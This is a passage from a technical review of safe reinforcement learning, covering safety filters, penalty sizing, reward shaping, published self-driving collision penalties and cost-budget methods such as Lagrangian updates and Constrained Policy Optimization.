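| SAC without a filter | Second most | Most | Well below the rollout-based filter in Circle |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Low within the step limit, but matched the others in Goal with more training |

In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned much faster than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the task encourages driving fast near the wall, so an unfiltered agent spends much of its training on runs that end in a violation. In Goal, where the shortest path is often clear, the filter made less difference to learning speed.

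The result is impressive, but the zero in the first row covers only the driving policy's training. The safety policy behind the filters had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal agent. If a simulator is available, a filter can be trained there and reused for any task with the same dynamics and failure states, which may justify the extra training.

The rollout-based filter also needs an accurate simulation of the car at every step. On a real car, if the simulation underestimated the stopping distance, the filter could allow a fatal move. A designer would need to choose a safe state for the simulation to end in, which a quadrotor can't reach just by switching off its motors.

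The experiments also do not test the theorem directly. The rollout-based filter is safe under its assumptions but not least restrictive, because it rejects a safe action if the fallback policy fails to stop afterward. The researchers chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations. Tuning a real machine this way would be expensive.

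### Does filtering harm learning?

Several earlier papers claim that filters limit what an agent can achieve, but Oh and colleagues call this a misconception. Studies in control engineering also found that an agent unaware of its filter may repeatedly propose unsafe actions, so that the overrides make the machine oscillate, an effect called chattering. Oh and colleagues support their view by citing other experiments in which filters made learning faster.

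The theorem is consistent with the reports of poor learning, because it describes agents that get arbitrarily close to the optimum and the agents in those reports didn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies a likely cause of the poor learning called *action aliasing*, in which the filter turns several proposed actions into the same executed action.

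In the turbine example, whether the agent proposes to raise the fuel by 0.05, keep it the same or cut it by 0.01, projection changes the action to a cut of 0.026. The next state and reward are the same in all three cases, so the agent cannot learn from experience that the last proposal was nearly safe and the first was far off.

Blocking unsafe actions can cause a problem for *actor-critic* algorithms, which train two neural networks. The actor proposes actions, and the critic estimates how much future reward they will bring. Training shifts the actor's proposals in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If blocking makes every proposal in a region lead to the same result, an accurate critic gives them all the same value, so its estimates provide no direction for improving the actor there.

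Designers can put the filter in either of two places. If it belongs to the *environment*, as in Oh and colleagues' method, the critic learns values for the agent's proposals, including unsafe ones. If it belongs to the *policy*, it acts as the last layer of the actor's network. The critic then learns values for the executed actions only, and the learning signal has to pass back through the filter:

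change in executed action = (sensitivity of the filter) × (change in proposal)

On the turbine, lowering the proposed increase from 0.05 to 0.04 doesn't change the executed increase, which stays at 0.026. The learning signal vanishes because the executed action doesn't respond to the change in the proposal. With several controls, only the part of the signal that points straight towards or away from the safe set disappears, so the actor can still learn to move along the set's edge.

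Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is in the policy or in the environment. For some algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution, including Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), even the training updates are identical. The updates differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3. A filter in the policy always blocks part of the training signal, whereas a filter in the environment removes that part completely only if the critic is perfect. In practice, the critic's errors can leave enough of a slope for the policy to follow.

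The experiments largely support this. With TD3, putting the filter in the environment gave a better average return (closer to zero) than putting it in the policy on three of four tasks: −49 against −66 for holding a simulated quadrotor steady, −34 against −51 for steering a robot around obstacles, and −16 against −26 for running a building's battery and heat pump. On the fourth task, balancing a pendulum, a filter in the policy did slightly better. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

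Filtering can harm learning, but the harm depends on the algorithm and on how the filter replaces actions. The filter may also be too cautious. Markgraf and colleagues' equivalence holds for any convex set of safe actions the designer supplies, but if that set excludes the best safe action, the agent can't find that action in either arrangement.

### Should an overridden agent also pay a penalty?

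A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, in proportion to the squared size of the correction:

penalty = w × (distance between proposed and executed action)²

With w = 1, the three turbine proposals would reduce the reward by about 0.0058, 0.0007 and 0.0003. All three still lead to the same executed action, but the nearly safe proposal now reduces the reward least, so the actor again has a gradient to follow.

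Penalizing the agent when the filter blocks its proposed action combines a soft penalty with a hard constraint. The filter blocks unsafe actions regardless of the penalty's size, so a badly chosen penalty weight w can't cause a violation. In principle, the penalty also needn't reduce the best achievable return, because an agent that proposes the best safe action directly never incurs it.

In practice it can still disrupt learning. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights with the filter in the environment. Each figure below is an average over seven training runs, and higher returns are better.

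| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| Robot and obstacles, TD3 | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
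| Robot and obstacles, A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| Battery and heat pump, TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
| Battery and heat pump, A2C | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

On the pendulum, the penalty's effect depended on the algorithm. A2C performed very poorly without a penalty and far better with a moderate one, while every penalty weight made TD3 worse. On the quadrotor, where the safe region surrounds the position the agent is trying to hold, the penalty helped both algorithms, and with TD3 it cut the number of interventions per test run from about 194 to 46.

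The robot had to get past an obstacle that always stood between it and its goal, so the best safe action was usually on the edge of the safe set. A large penalty made results worse here. With A2C and w = 2, the return fell from −19.5 to −56.1, and interventions rose from 57 to 100 per run, although the penalty was meant to reduce them. Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since results on this task typically varied by 15 to 20 points.

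Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often worked better than either a constant penalty or no penalty. They say that experiments on a real quadrotor have since confirmed this.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty on the reward can't restore the signal, because the filter itself blocks it. Markgraf and colleagues tested two alternatives that act directly on the proposed action. One adds the squared correction to the actor's training loss, which draws proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. Their new method trains a second critic to predict future penalties, so it can draw proposals into the interior. With the best weight for each task, both methods improved TD3's return on all four tasks. The second critic did better on three, and the simpler loss did better on the obstacle task, where proposals should be at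 the edge.

With one of these additions, a filter in the policy matched or beat a filter in the environment with penalties, but took about 3 to 12 times as long to train. For most designers, the sensible starting point is therefore a filter in the environment with no penalty. If the agent keeps triggering the filter, they can then try a small penalty weight.

### Learning values from safe actions only

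Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, change what the critic learns instead of adding a penalty. Their agent, RLPD-GX, learns from a mixture of recorded data and its own experience. It proposes actions freely, and a "Guardian" projects each one onto the safe set. The agent stores the executed action in memory, not the proposed one. When the critic estimates the value of a next state, it considers only the safe actions available there, a step called a guarded backup. They prove that repeated guarded backups converge to the best values achievable under the safety rule.

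Across 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play in each, the method averaged 3.02 on a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 1. The best rival averaged 2.69. In Q*bert, removing the guarded backup lowered the score from 17,464 to 13,478, about as much as removing the whole Guardian did. This suggests that much of the benefit came from giving the critic accurate information about the filter.

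The safety evidence is less convincing. In a replay of difficult situations from the game Seaquest, the filter's median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. But a filter whose rule covered every violation would have prevented them all, so either the rule must have missed some or the test must have measured something other than what the filter guarantees. The method assumes that designers supply a correct rule for every state and action. The projection also assumes a meaningful distance between actions, which is hard to define for Atari joystick buttons. The paper gives the method's Seaquest score as 7,245 in one comparison and 3,062 in another, so its figures need independent confirmation.

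### Soft shaping in training, a hard filter in use

Kushwaha and Biron's compromise is to use soft reward shaping during training and a hard filter once the agent is in use. These results only partly support it. The quadrotor experiments support combining the two, since the agent learned from a penalty to avoid proposing actions that the filter would have blocked. An agent trained that way should need fewer overrides later.

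The evidence for leaving the filter off during training is weaker. Oh and colleagues' theorem covers an agent that uses the same filter during and after training. An agent that first meets the filter after training has learned values for actions it can no longer take, and the best action still allowed may be one it never practised. The reports of chattering suggest that this mismatch can cause problems. In the car experiments, the filtered agents also learned at least as well as the unfiltered one, so leaving the filter off would have saved only the time needed to run it.

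The compromise makes the most sense when the agent trains in a simulator and the filter is slow to compute. Designers can train with soft shaping first and switch the filter on for the last part of training, so the agent can adapt to it before controlling a real machine.

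## How large must a penalty be to keep an agent safe?

When designers choose a fixed soft penalty before training, they also choose how much risk of harm the agent will accept for a given reward, even if they never calculate it. Suppose the mop robot loses 100 points when it touches an outlet and gains 1 point from a shortcut past it. If it maximises expected reward, it takes the shortcut whenever the chance of a touch is below 1%. A penalty of 1,000 lowers that limit to 0.1%.

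A delayed penalty deters the robot less because it is discounted. If the damage comes ten steps after the shortcut and γ = 0.9, the risk that the robot accepts rises from 1% to 2.9%.

When nothing is random, an action either leads to damage or doesn't, so a large enough penalty makes every damaging action worse than every safe one. Once the agent has finished learning, the soft penalty has the same effect as a hard constraint. Most of the theory about how large the penalty must be deals with this case.

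### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers also add rewards to speed up learning. A robot that has to cross a building before it can mop gets no reward for a long time, so its designers might add a point for every metre of progress. If they don't subtract points when it moves back, the robot can earn more by driving in circles than by mopping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids this. The designers choose a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number. For a move from state s to state s′ they add

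F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a whole run, all the terms cancel except those for the first and last states. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the result for a run from s₀ to s_T as

new return = old return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the middle term shrinks to zero. The last term depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A single step around a loop may still earn extra reward (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but no policy can raise its total by looping. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an agent without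 shaping that starts with different estimates of its action values.

A safety penalty can't take this form, because later rewards would cancel it. Suppose the designers give the outlet a potential of −100 and every other state 0, with γ = 0.9. Touching the outlet then gives the robot a penalty of 90. Moving away one step later gives it a reward of 100, which is worth 90 after discounting and so cancels the penalty. If the robot stays at the outlet forever, it gets a reward of 10 per step, and those rewards also add up to 90 after discounting.

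If touching the outlet ends the run, the agent never receives the later shaping reward that would cancel the penalty. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero in every terminal state, or shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A potential of −100 in a terminal failure state acts as an ordinary penalty of 90.

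Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. This is a risk for someone who only wants faster learning, but a safety penalty relies on being able to change which policy is optimal. If the quickest route runs over the outlet, the penalty is meant to make a different route optimal.

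### Deriving a sufficient penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculated a penalty large enough to keep an agent safe when nothing is random, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. The designers mark the failure states but don't need to know which states are irrecoverable. An agent that enters a failure state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

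They also assume that failure comes soon after it becomes unavoidable. Let H be the largest number of steps this can take, counting from the action that makes failure unavoidable. For example, a car going too fast to stop for a pedestrian will hit them within the time it would need to brake to a halt.

The derivation compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then pay C forever:

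r_max(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) − C(γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …) = [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, and at worst it collects r_min at every step, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). The penalty is large enough if the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The turbine simulation provides plausible values. Its reward can't exceed 3.61, and anything below the floor of −1 counts as failure, so r_max = 3.61 and r_min = −1. Starting from full power, the agent needs nine cuts to bring the fuel down to 0.5, where the humming stops growing, so H = 10 is a reasonable assumption. The last column shows the total discounted penalty from the moment of failure, C/(1 − γ).

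| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure H | Penalty per step C | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.6 | 96 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.5 | 149 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1.05 | 1,046 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 891 | 8,909 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4.0 | 401 |

The fourth row is so large because at γ = 0.9 a penalty 50 steps away counts for only about 0.5% of its size, which makes slow failures hard to deter. The total also rises as γ approaches 1, because failure has to be worse than a long run of small negative rewards. At γ = 0.999, a safe turbine that received −1 at every step forever would have a return of −1,000, so failure would need a return below that.

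The bound is very conservative because no sensibly run turbine earns −1 per step forever. The best policy for the simulation averages about 1.17 per step, which gives a discounted total of roughly 117 at γ = 0.99, while ten steps at the maximum reward total only 35. If failure ended the run, the lost reward alone would usually deter a far-sighted agent. At γ = 0.9, these totals are about 12 and 24, so a short-sighted agent might prefer to wreck the turbine.

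### Penalties in imagined runs

Even a penalty of the right size doesn't help an agent that hasn't yet encountered it. Thomas and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a model of its surroundings and practise in it. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), simulates ten steps from each of a set of states the agent has actually visited. If a simulated run ends in failure, the agent learns from the penalty without doing any real damage. The algorithm recalculates C as the range of observed rewards widens.

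A model can be wrong, so the theory uses one that predicts a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. The agent gives each action a pessimistic value based on the worst state in its set. If at least one action has a pessimistic value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value is certain to be safe. Far from the agent's data, the sets may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold.

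The working algorithm learns several neural network models and averages over them instead of assuming the worst case, because that assumption was too conservative and probably harmed exploration. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the tested version.

The tests used four simulated robots, a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid, which earned reward for moving forward. An episode ended when the robot committed a safety violation, which meant touching the ground with its head for the cheetah and falling over for the others. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus that three of these tasks normally pay for staying upright, since it would have built the safety rule into the ordinary reward. They ran each algorithm five times. SMBPO earned similar or better returns than several model-free safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. The same model-based algorithm without the penalty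 learned about as quickly but committed more violations.

SMBPO still had violations during training. This is consistent with the bound, which covers only the optimal policy for the penalised problem, and an agent in training hasn't found that policy yet. SMBPO also collects its first data with random actions, which no penalty can make safe. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand at different values, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

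### Why a larger penalty needn't hurt

Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a finite penalty p* above which every optimal policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further doesn't make the agent needlessly cautious. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the increase lowers only the values of states outside the viability kernel.

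The proof needs these conditions:

- The system is deterministic and starts inside the viability kernel.
- Rewards are bounded.
- Once the system leaves the kernel, it fails within some maximum time T.
- The penalised problem has an optimal policy, and the agent finds it.

For a system that moves in continuous time, they give the formula

p* = (Rτ − V_min) × e^(T/τ) − Rτ

Here the agent receives the penalty once, when it fails. R is the highest reward per unit of time outside the kernel, and V_min is the lowest value of any state inside it, assuming the agent acts as well as it safely can. τ serves the same purpose as the discount factor, and a larger τ means the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

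In their shelf example, where the robot earns more by falling than by staying on the shelf, p* grows quickly with the duration of the fall. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and τ = 1, a fall that lasts 1 unit of time requires a penalty of about 4.4, and one that lasts 5 units requires about 295. Raising τ to 5 lowers the latter to about 17. Massiani and colleagues suggest that if one failure leads to another, designers should penalise the first. Here, that would mean penalising the robot for going over the edge, if a sensor can detect this, instead of for hitting the ground.

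The required penalty also depends on the ordinary reward. They calculated it for three reward functions on their simulated satellite, with the same failure states and γ = 0.6 each time:

| Reward function | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit at rest, 0 elsewhere | Any penalty above 0 |
| 1 anywhere near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, minus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

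The second function rewards the satellite for passing the target distance even when it is moving too fast to be saved. The third lowers the reward in some safe states, since a satellite may need its thruster to stay safe. A penalty that works with one reward function can therefore fail after a small change to another part of the reward, so designers who add hints to the reward should check the penalty again.

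Practitioners can rarely calculate p*, because V_min and T depend on dynamics they don't know. They could instead choose a very large penalty, as the theorem suggests, but each of the theorem's conditions can fail.

### When safe actions also carry some risk

When outcomes are random, even a careful agent sometimes incurs the penalty. Suppose one route has a 4% chance of failure, and a second has a 5% chance but earns 10 points more. The agent takes the second route unless the penalty is above 1,000. If the risks are 4.9% and 5%, the penalty has to be above 10,000 to make the agent take the safer route. No fixed penalty keeps the agent below a chosen level of risk in every case, because one route can be just under the limit and another just over it, with an arbitrarily small difference in risk.

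Thomas and colleagues run into this problem when they outline an extension to random systems. They want the agent to prefer any action whose risk of eventual failure is below p to any action whose risk is p or more. Their formula for the penalty divides by qγᴴ − p, where q is a lower bound on the chance that one of the riskier actions leads to failure within H steps. The derivation needs the divisor to be positive. But q can't be larger than p, as they note, so the divisor is always negative when γ is below 1, and the outline gives no valid penalty.

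Where no controller can rule failure out, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the agent's policy worse.

A fixed penalty is also poorly suited to holding risk at a chosen level, as one of their examples shows. An agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a rewarding action that leads to failure. The designers allow a little risk, and the best policy within that limit takes the rewarding action with probability 0.1. But the agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 scores the same, so the agent may settle on any of them.

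### When the policy itself is random

Many algorithms, including the soft actor-critic used in the filtered car experiments, add a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the agent's choices are. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value, so every action has a nonzero probability, however low its value.

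Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, conclude that with entropy regularisation no finite penalty makes the optimal policy completely safe. A large enough penalty only brings the probability of each unsafe action below some chosen δ. With one safe and one unsafe action, that probability is

1 / (1 + e^(gap/α))

where the gap is the difference between their values. With α = 1, a gap of 6.9 brings it down to 0.1% per step, which still adds up over a long run. With α = 10, the same gap leaves a probability of 33%, so designers who raise the temperature have to raise the penalty too.

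Designers can avoid this after training by deploying an agent that always takes its most likely action. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, that action is safe in every state of the viability kernel. Such an agent may also cope better with disturbances. In one experiment, agents controlling a simulated pendulum received more reward as it leaned closer to 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold, and a penalty if it passed 90 degrees. Agents that had trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger random pushes.

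They also earned less reward. On a hopping robot, higher temperatures again made the agent more robust but slowed its gait, and some training runs produced an agent that stood still. Entropy regularisation can give the final policy a safety margin, but the random policy that gathers the training data will sometimes choose unsafe actions.

### Penalties that are too large

The theorem shows that a larger penalty doesn't change the best policy, but it doesn't cover how easily an agent can find that policy. Massiani and colleagues treat the values inside and outside the viability kernel as independent, which is reasonable if the agent stores a separate value for each state. But a neural network estimates all the values with the same weights, so learning that one state is worth −10,000 can distort its estimates for safe states nearby. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case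 is an open question. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

In *ROSARL* ("reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest penalty that keeps an agent safe. They consider tasks with undiscounted rewards in which every run eventually ends, either safely or in an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, so the definition still works when no policy can bring that probability to zero.

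The simplest example is a chain of states. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state and the other leads to the goal in two steps. Every step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent goes there because it is the quickest way to stop losing reward. The agent heads for the goal only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

For the general case they propose what they call the Minmax penalty:

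reward on unsafe ending = min( r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D / K )

The diameter, D, is the longest expected length of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability, K, describes how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes come to depend entirely on chance. For the chain, r_min = −1, r_max = 0, D = 2 and K = 1, which gives −2, as expected.

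Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward below this value produces a safe optimal policy. They also claim that any reward above it produces an unsafe one, which looks too strong. If each of the two actions at the start of the chain has the other's effect a quarter of the time, and the step to the goal also fails a quarter of the time, then K is 0.5 and the formula gives −4. Comparing the two actions directly shows that any reward below about −2.33 is enough, so the formula gives a sufficient penalty but not always the smallest one.

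An agent can't easily measure D or K, so the practical algorithm uses the value estimates that the agent is learning anyway. It keeps track of the lowest and highest rewards and values so far, and each time the agent enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the lower of

- the lowest reward so far, and
- the lowest value minus the highest value.

The penalty estimate starts at zero. In a random environment, each accident can lower the agent's value estimates and so increase the next penalty. Designers have nothing to tune, but the agent learns the size of the penalty partly from accidents. The method aims for a safe final policy and does not keep the agent safe during training.

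The first test of the learned penalty used a small grid with a patch of lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's moves. Larger fixed penalties slowed learning and smaller ones led to more deaths in the lava, while the learned penalty balanced speed and safety well. The second test used a Safety Gym navigation task, modified so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten training runs, the standard algorithm TRPO kept a fairly high failure rate. So did CPO and a version of TRPO with an adjustable penalty, even though both had a permitted cost of zero. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often, but its return was lower.

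The method did less well in the original version of the task, where the agent can hit a hazard and carry on. The agent still had fewer violations than with the other methods but had difficulty earning reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case. The method also penalizes every unsafe ending equally, although they suggest that designers could weight the penalty so that breaking a vase is penalized less than injuring a child.

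### What published driving penalties imply

No policy can rule out a crash on a real road, so the size of the collision penalty determines how much crash risk an agent will accept in exchange for other rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that some designers of self-driving agents choose the penalty by hand, while others base it on the damage or the speed of impact. None of the safety standards it examined defines safety in a way that designers could use to set the penalty.

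In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked what such penalties imply. They reviewed 19 publications, examined the reward functions of ten in detail and could do the necessary calculations for nine. The calculations compare a successful trip, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space.

Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre driven and nothing while parked. With a collision penalty of 40, a car that crashes after 5 kilometres earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, so it scores higher by crashing than by staying parked. Seven of the nine published reward functions had this flaw.

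A function that passes this test may still accept far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues find the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

return when parked = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

They then convert p into kilometres per crash, which in the example equals the penalty divided by the points per kilometre. With a penalty of 1,000, driving is worthwhile even for a car that crashes every 100 kilometres. Requiring a million kilometres per crash would take a penalty of 10 million.

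For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but no plausible error in it would explain a gap that large.

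All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. This probably explains the low penalties, because designers who work this way choose a penalty that helps the agent learn, even if it doesn't reflect how bad a crash is. Many of the reward functions also contained hints that could work against safety. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. At least 13 of the 19 publications used some form of shaping, and none of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined closely discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged.

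One practical argument for low penalties is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The second option penalizes crashes least when the car drives worst, so it is suitable only for training in a simulator.

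## What does a cost budget with an adjustable penalty guarantee?

Designers who set the penalty for each accident by hand have to choose it before they know how the agent will respond. They often find it easier to say how much harm they can tolerate. With a *cost budget*, they specify that amount, and the learning algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the agent within it.

The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which each step has a cost c as well as a reward r. A policy π has an expected return J_r(π) and an expected total cost J_c(π), with costs discounted in the same way as rewards:

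J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The problem is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the budget. When there are few states and actions and the model is known, linear programming solves this exactly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that there was no comparable method for robots with neural network policies.

Discounting makes later violations count less against the budget. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 uses less than 1% as much of the budget as one at the start.

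### Searching for the right penalty

The standard approach combines reward and cost in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. While λ stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each reward is r − λc. After measuring the cost of the current policy, the algorithm adjusts the penalty:

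λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Methods that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ are called *primal-dual* methods.

Suppose each episode is a single choice between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0. The cost budget is 0.3, so the best policy within it chooses the risky action 30% of the time. The table starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.5, and assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each new λ.

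| Update | λ | Agent's policy | Expected cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always takes the risk | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Always takes the risk | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | Always takes the risk | 1 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | Never takes the risk | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | Always takes the risk | 1 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.25 | Never takes the risk | 0 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 1.10 | Never takes the risk | 0 | 0.95 |
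| 8 | 0.95 | Always takes the risk | 1 | 1.30 |

λ rises by 0.35 after a risky policy and falls by 0.15 after a safe one, so in the long run 30% of the policies are risky. The average over all of training meets the budget exactly, but every individual policy is either far over it or needlessly cautious. A designer who stopped after update 8 would deploy an agent that always takes the risk.

Real agents change their policies gradually, which smooths these swings without removing their cause. λ responds only to costs that have already occurred, and it keeps rising until the cost falls below the budget, by which time it may be too high. An entropy bonus, as in soft actor-critic, can help by giving λ a value at which it can settle. With temperature α, the agent in the example takes the risk 30% of the time when λ = 1 + 0.85α.

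Achiam and colleagues saw this lag in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. A primal-dual method kept the robot roughly within budget until about update 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then jumped because λ could not rise as fast as the robot improved. Such a method guarantees a policy within the budget only after learning has converged.

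Starting with a high λ is a poor remedy. With an initial value of 1,000, simpler robots stayed within budget but sometimes earned much less reward. The algorithm also lowers λ again while the agent stays within budget, so λ can still be too low when the agent learns a new skill.

### What Constrained Policy Optimization promises

Achiam and colleagues' own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), is designed to keep every policy within the budget during learning. It predicts the cost of a new policy from data that the old one collected. These predictions are reliable only when the two policies are similar, so each update must stay inside a *trust region*, where the average difference between the old and new action probabilities is at most δ. Within that region, CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most d. It also computes λ from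 scratch at every update instead of adjusting an old value that could lag behind.

The new policy may still exceed the budget, but only by a limited amount:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, that results from the new policy's choice of action. The formula divides by (1 − γ)², so the guarantee is weak for a far-sighted agent, whose γ is close to 1. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it allows an excess of 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the permitted excess to about 1.3, out of a possible total of 10.

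*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives similar bounds for a related method and finds the same weakness unless the trust region shrinks as γ approaches 1. Like the original bounds, these omit the error from estimating costs from a limited number of episodes.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps every policy within the budget if the initial one is, but they didn't use it because its steps would have been too small when γ is close to 1. The update they ran is even looser than the formula above, since it treats the cost as a linear function of the network's weights. If an update goes wrong and no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced the FOCOPS method, CPO's approximations often make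 such steps necessary and can waste samples.

The abstract of the CPO paper promises "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", while Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for the method. Their stricter reading is better for a designer, because "near" can allow costs far above the budget.

CPO did much better in experiments than its bound suggests. On tasks with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, it quickly brought the cost to about the limit and kept it there, while the primal-dual method overshot or undershot. Most of these tests gave CPO an extra safety margin by adding to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. Without that prediction, the cost was still close to the limit.

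### Can a single reward express a budget?

The same researchers compared CPO with fixed penalties on the four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the agent incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Setting a budget instead means designers don't have to tune the penalty by hand. Researchers disagree about whether budgets are only more convenient than penalties or can express goals that no single reward can.

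The *reward hypothesis*, associated with Richard Sutton, is that any goal can be stated as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. The choice between a risky and a safe action looks like a counterexample. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 1 minus a fixed penalty λ, and the safe action gives 0. An agent that takes the risk with probability p then has an expected reward of p(1 − λ). As in a similar example from Massiani and colleagues, the agent should always take the risk if λ is below 1 and never take it if λ is above 1, while at λ = 1 every p gives the same expected reward. No penalty makes taking the risk 30% of the time the only optimal policy, and no other reward would either, because any ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy without randomness.

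Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends partly on what "express" means. With λ = 1, the 30% policy is *one* of the best policies, so the reward allows it. But always taking the risk scores equally well, so the reward does not convey the budget.

A defender can also argue that there is no reason to want the 30% policy, because the agent should always take the risk if it is worth taking and never take it otherwise. On this view, the agent chooses at random only because the designer set a limit without assigning a penalty to harm. This argument is strong when the designer controls both the rewards and the consequences. It is weaker when the limit comes from outside, such as a legal cap on a factory's average emissions, which the owner has to meet no matter how much a little more pollution would earn.

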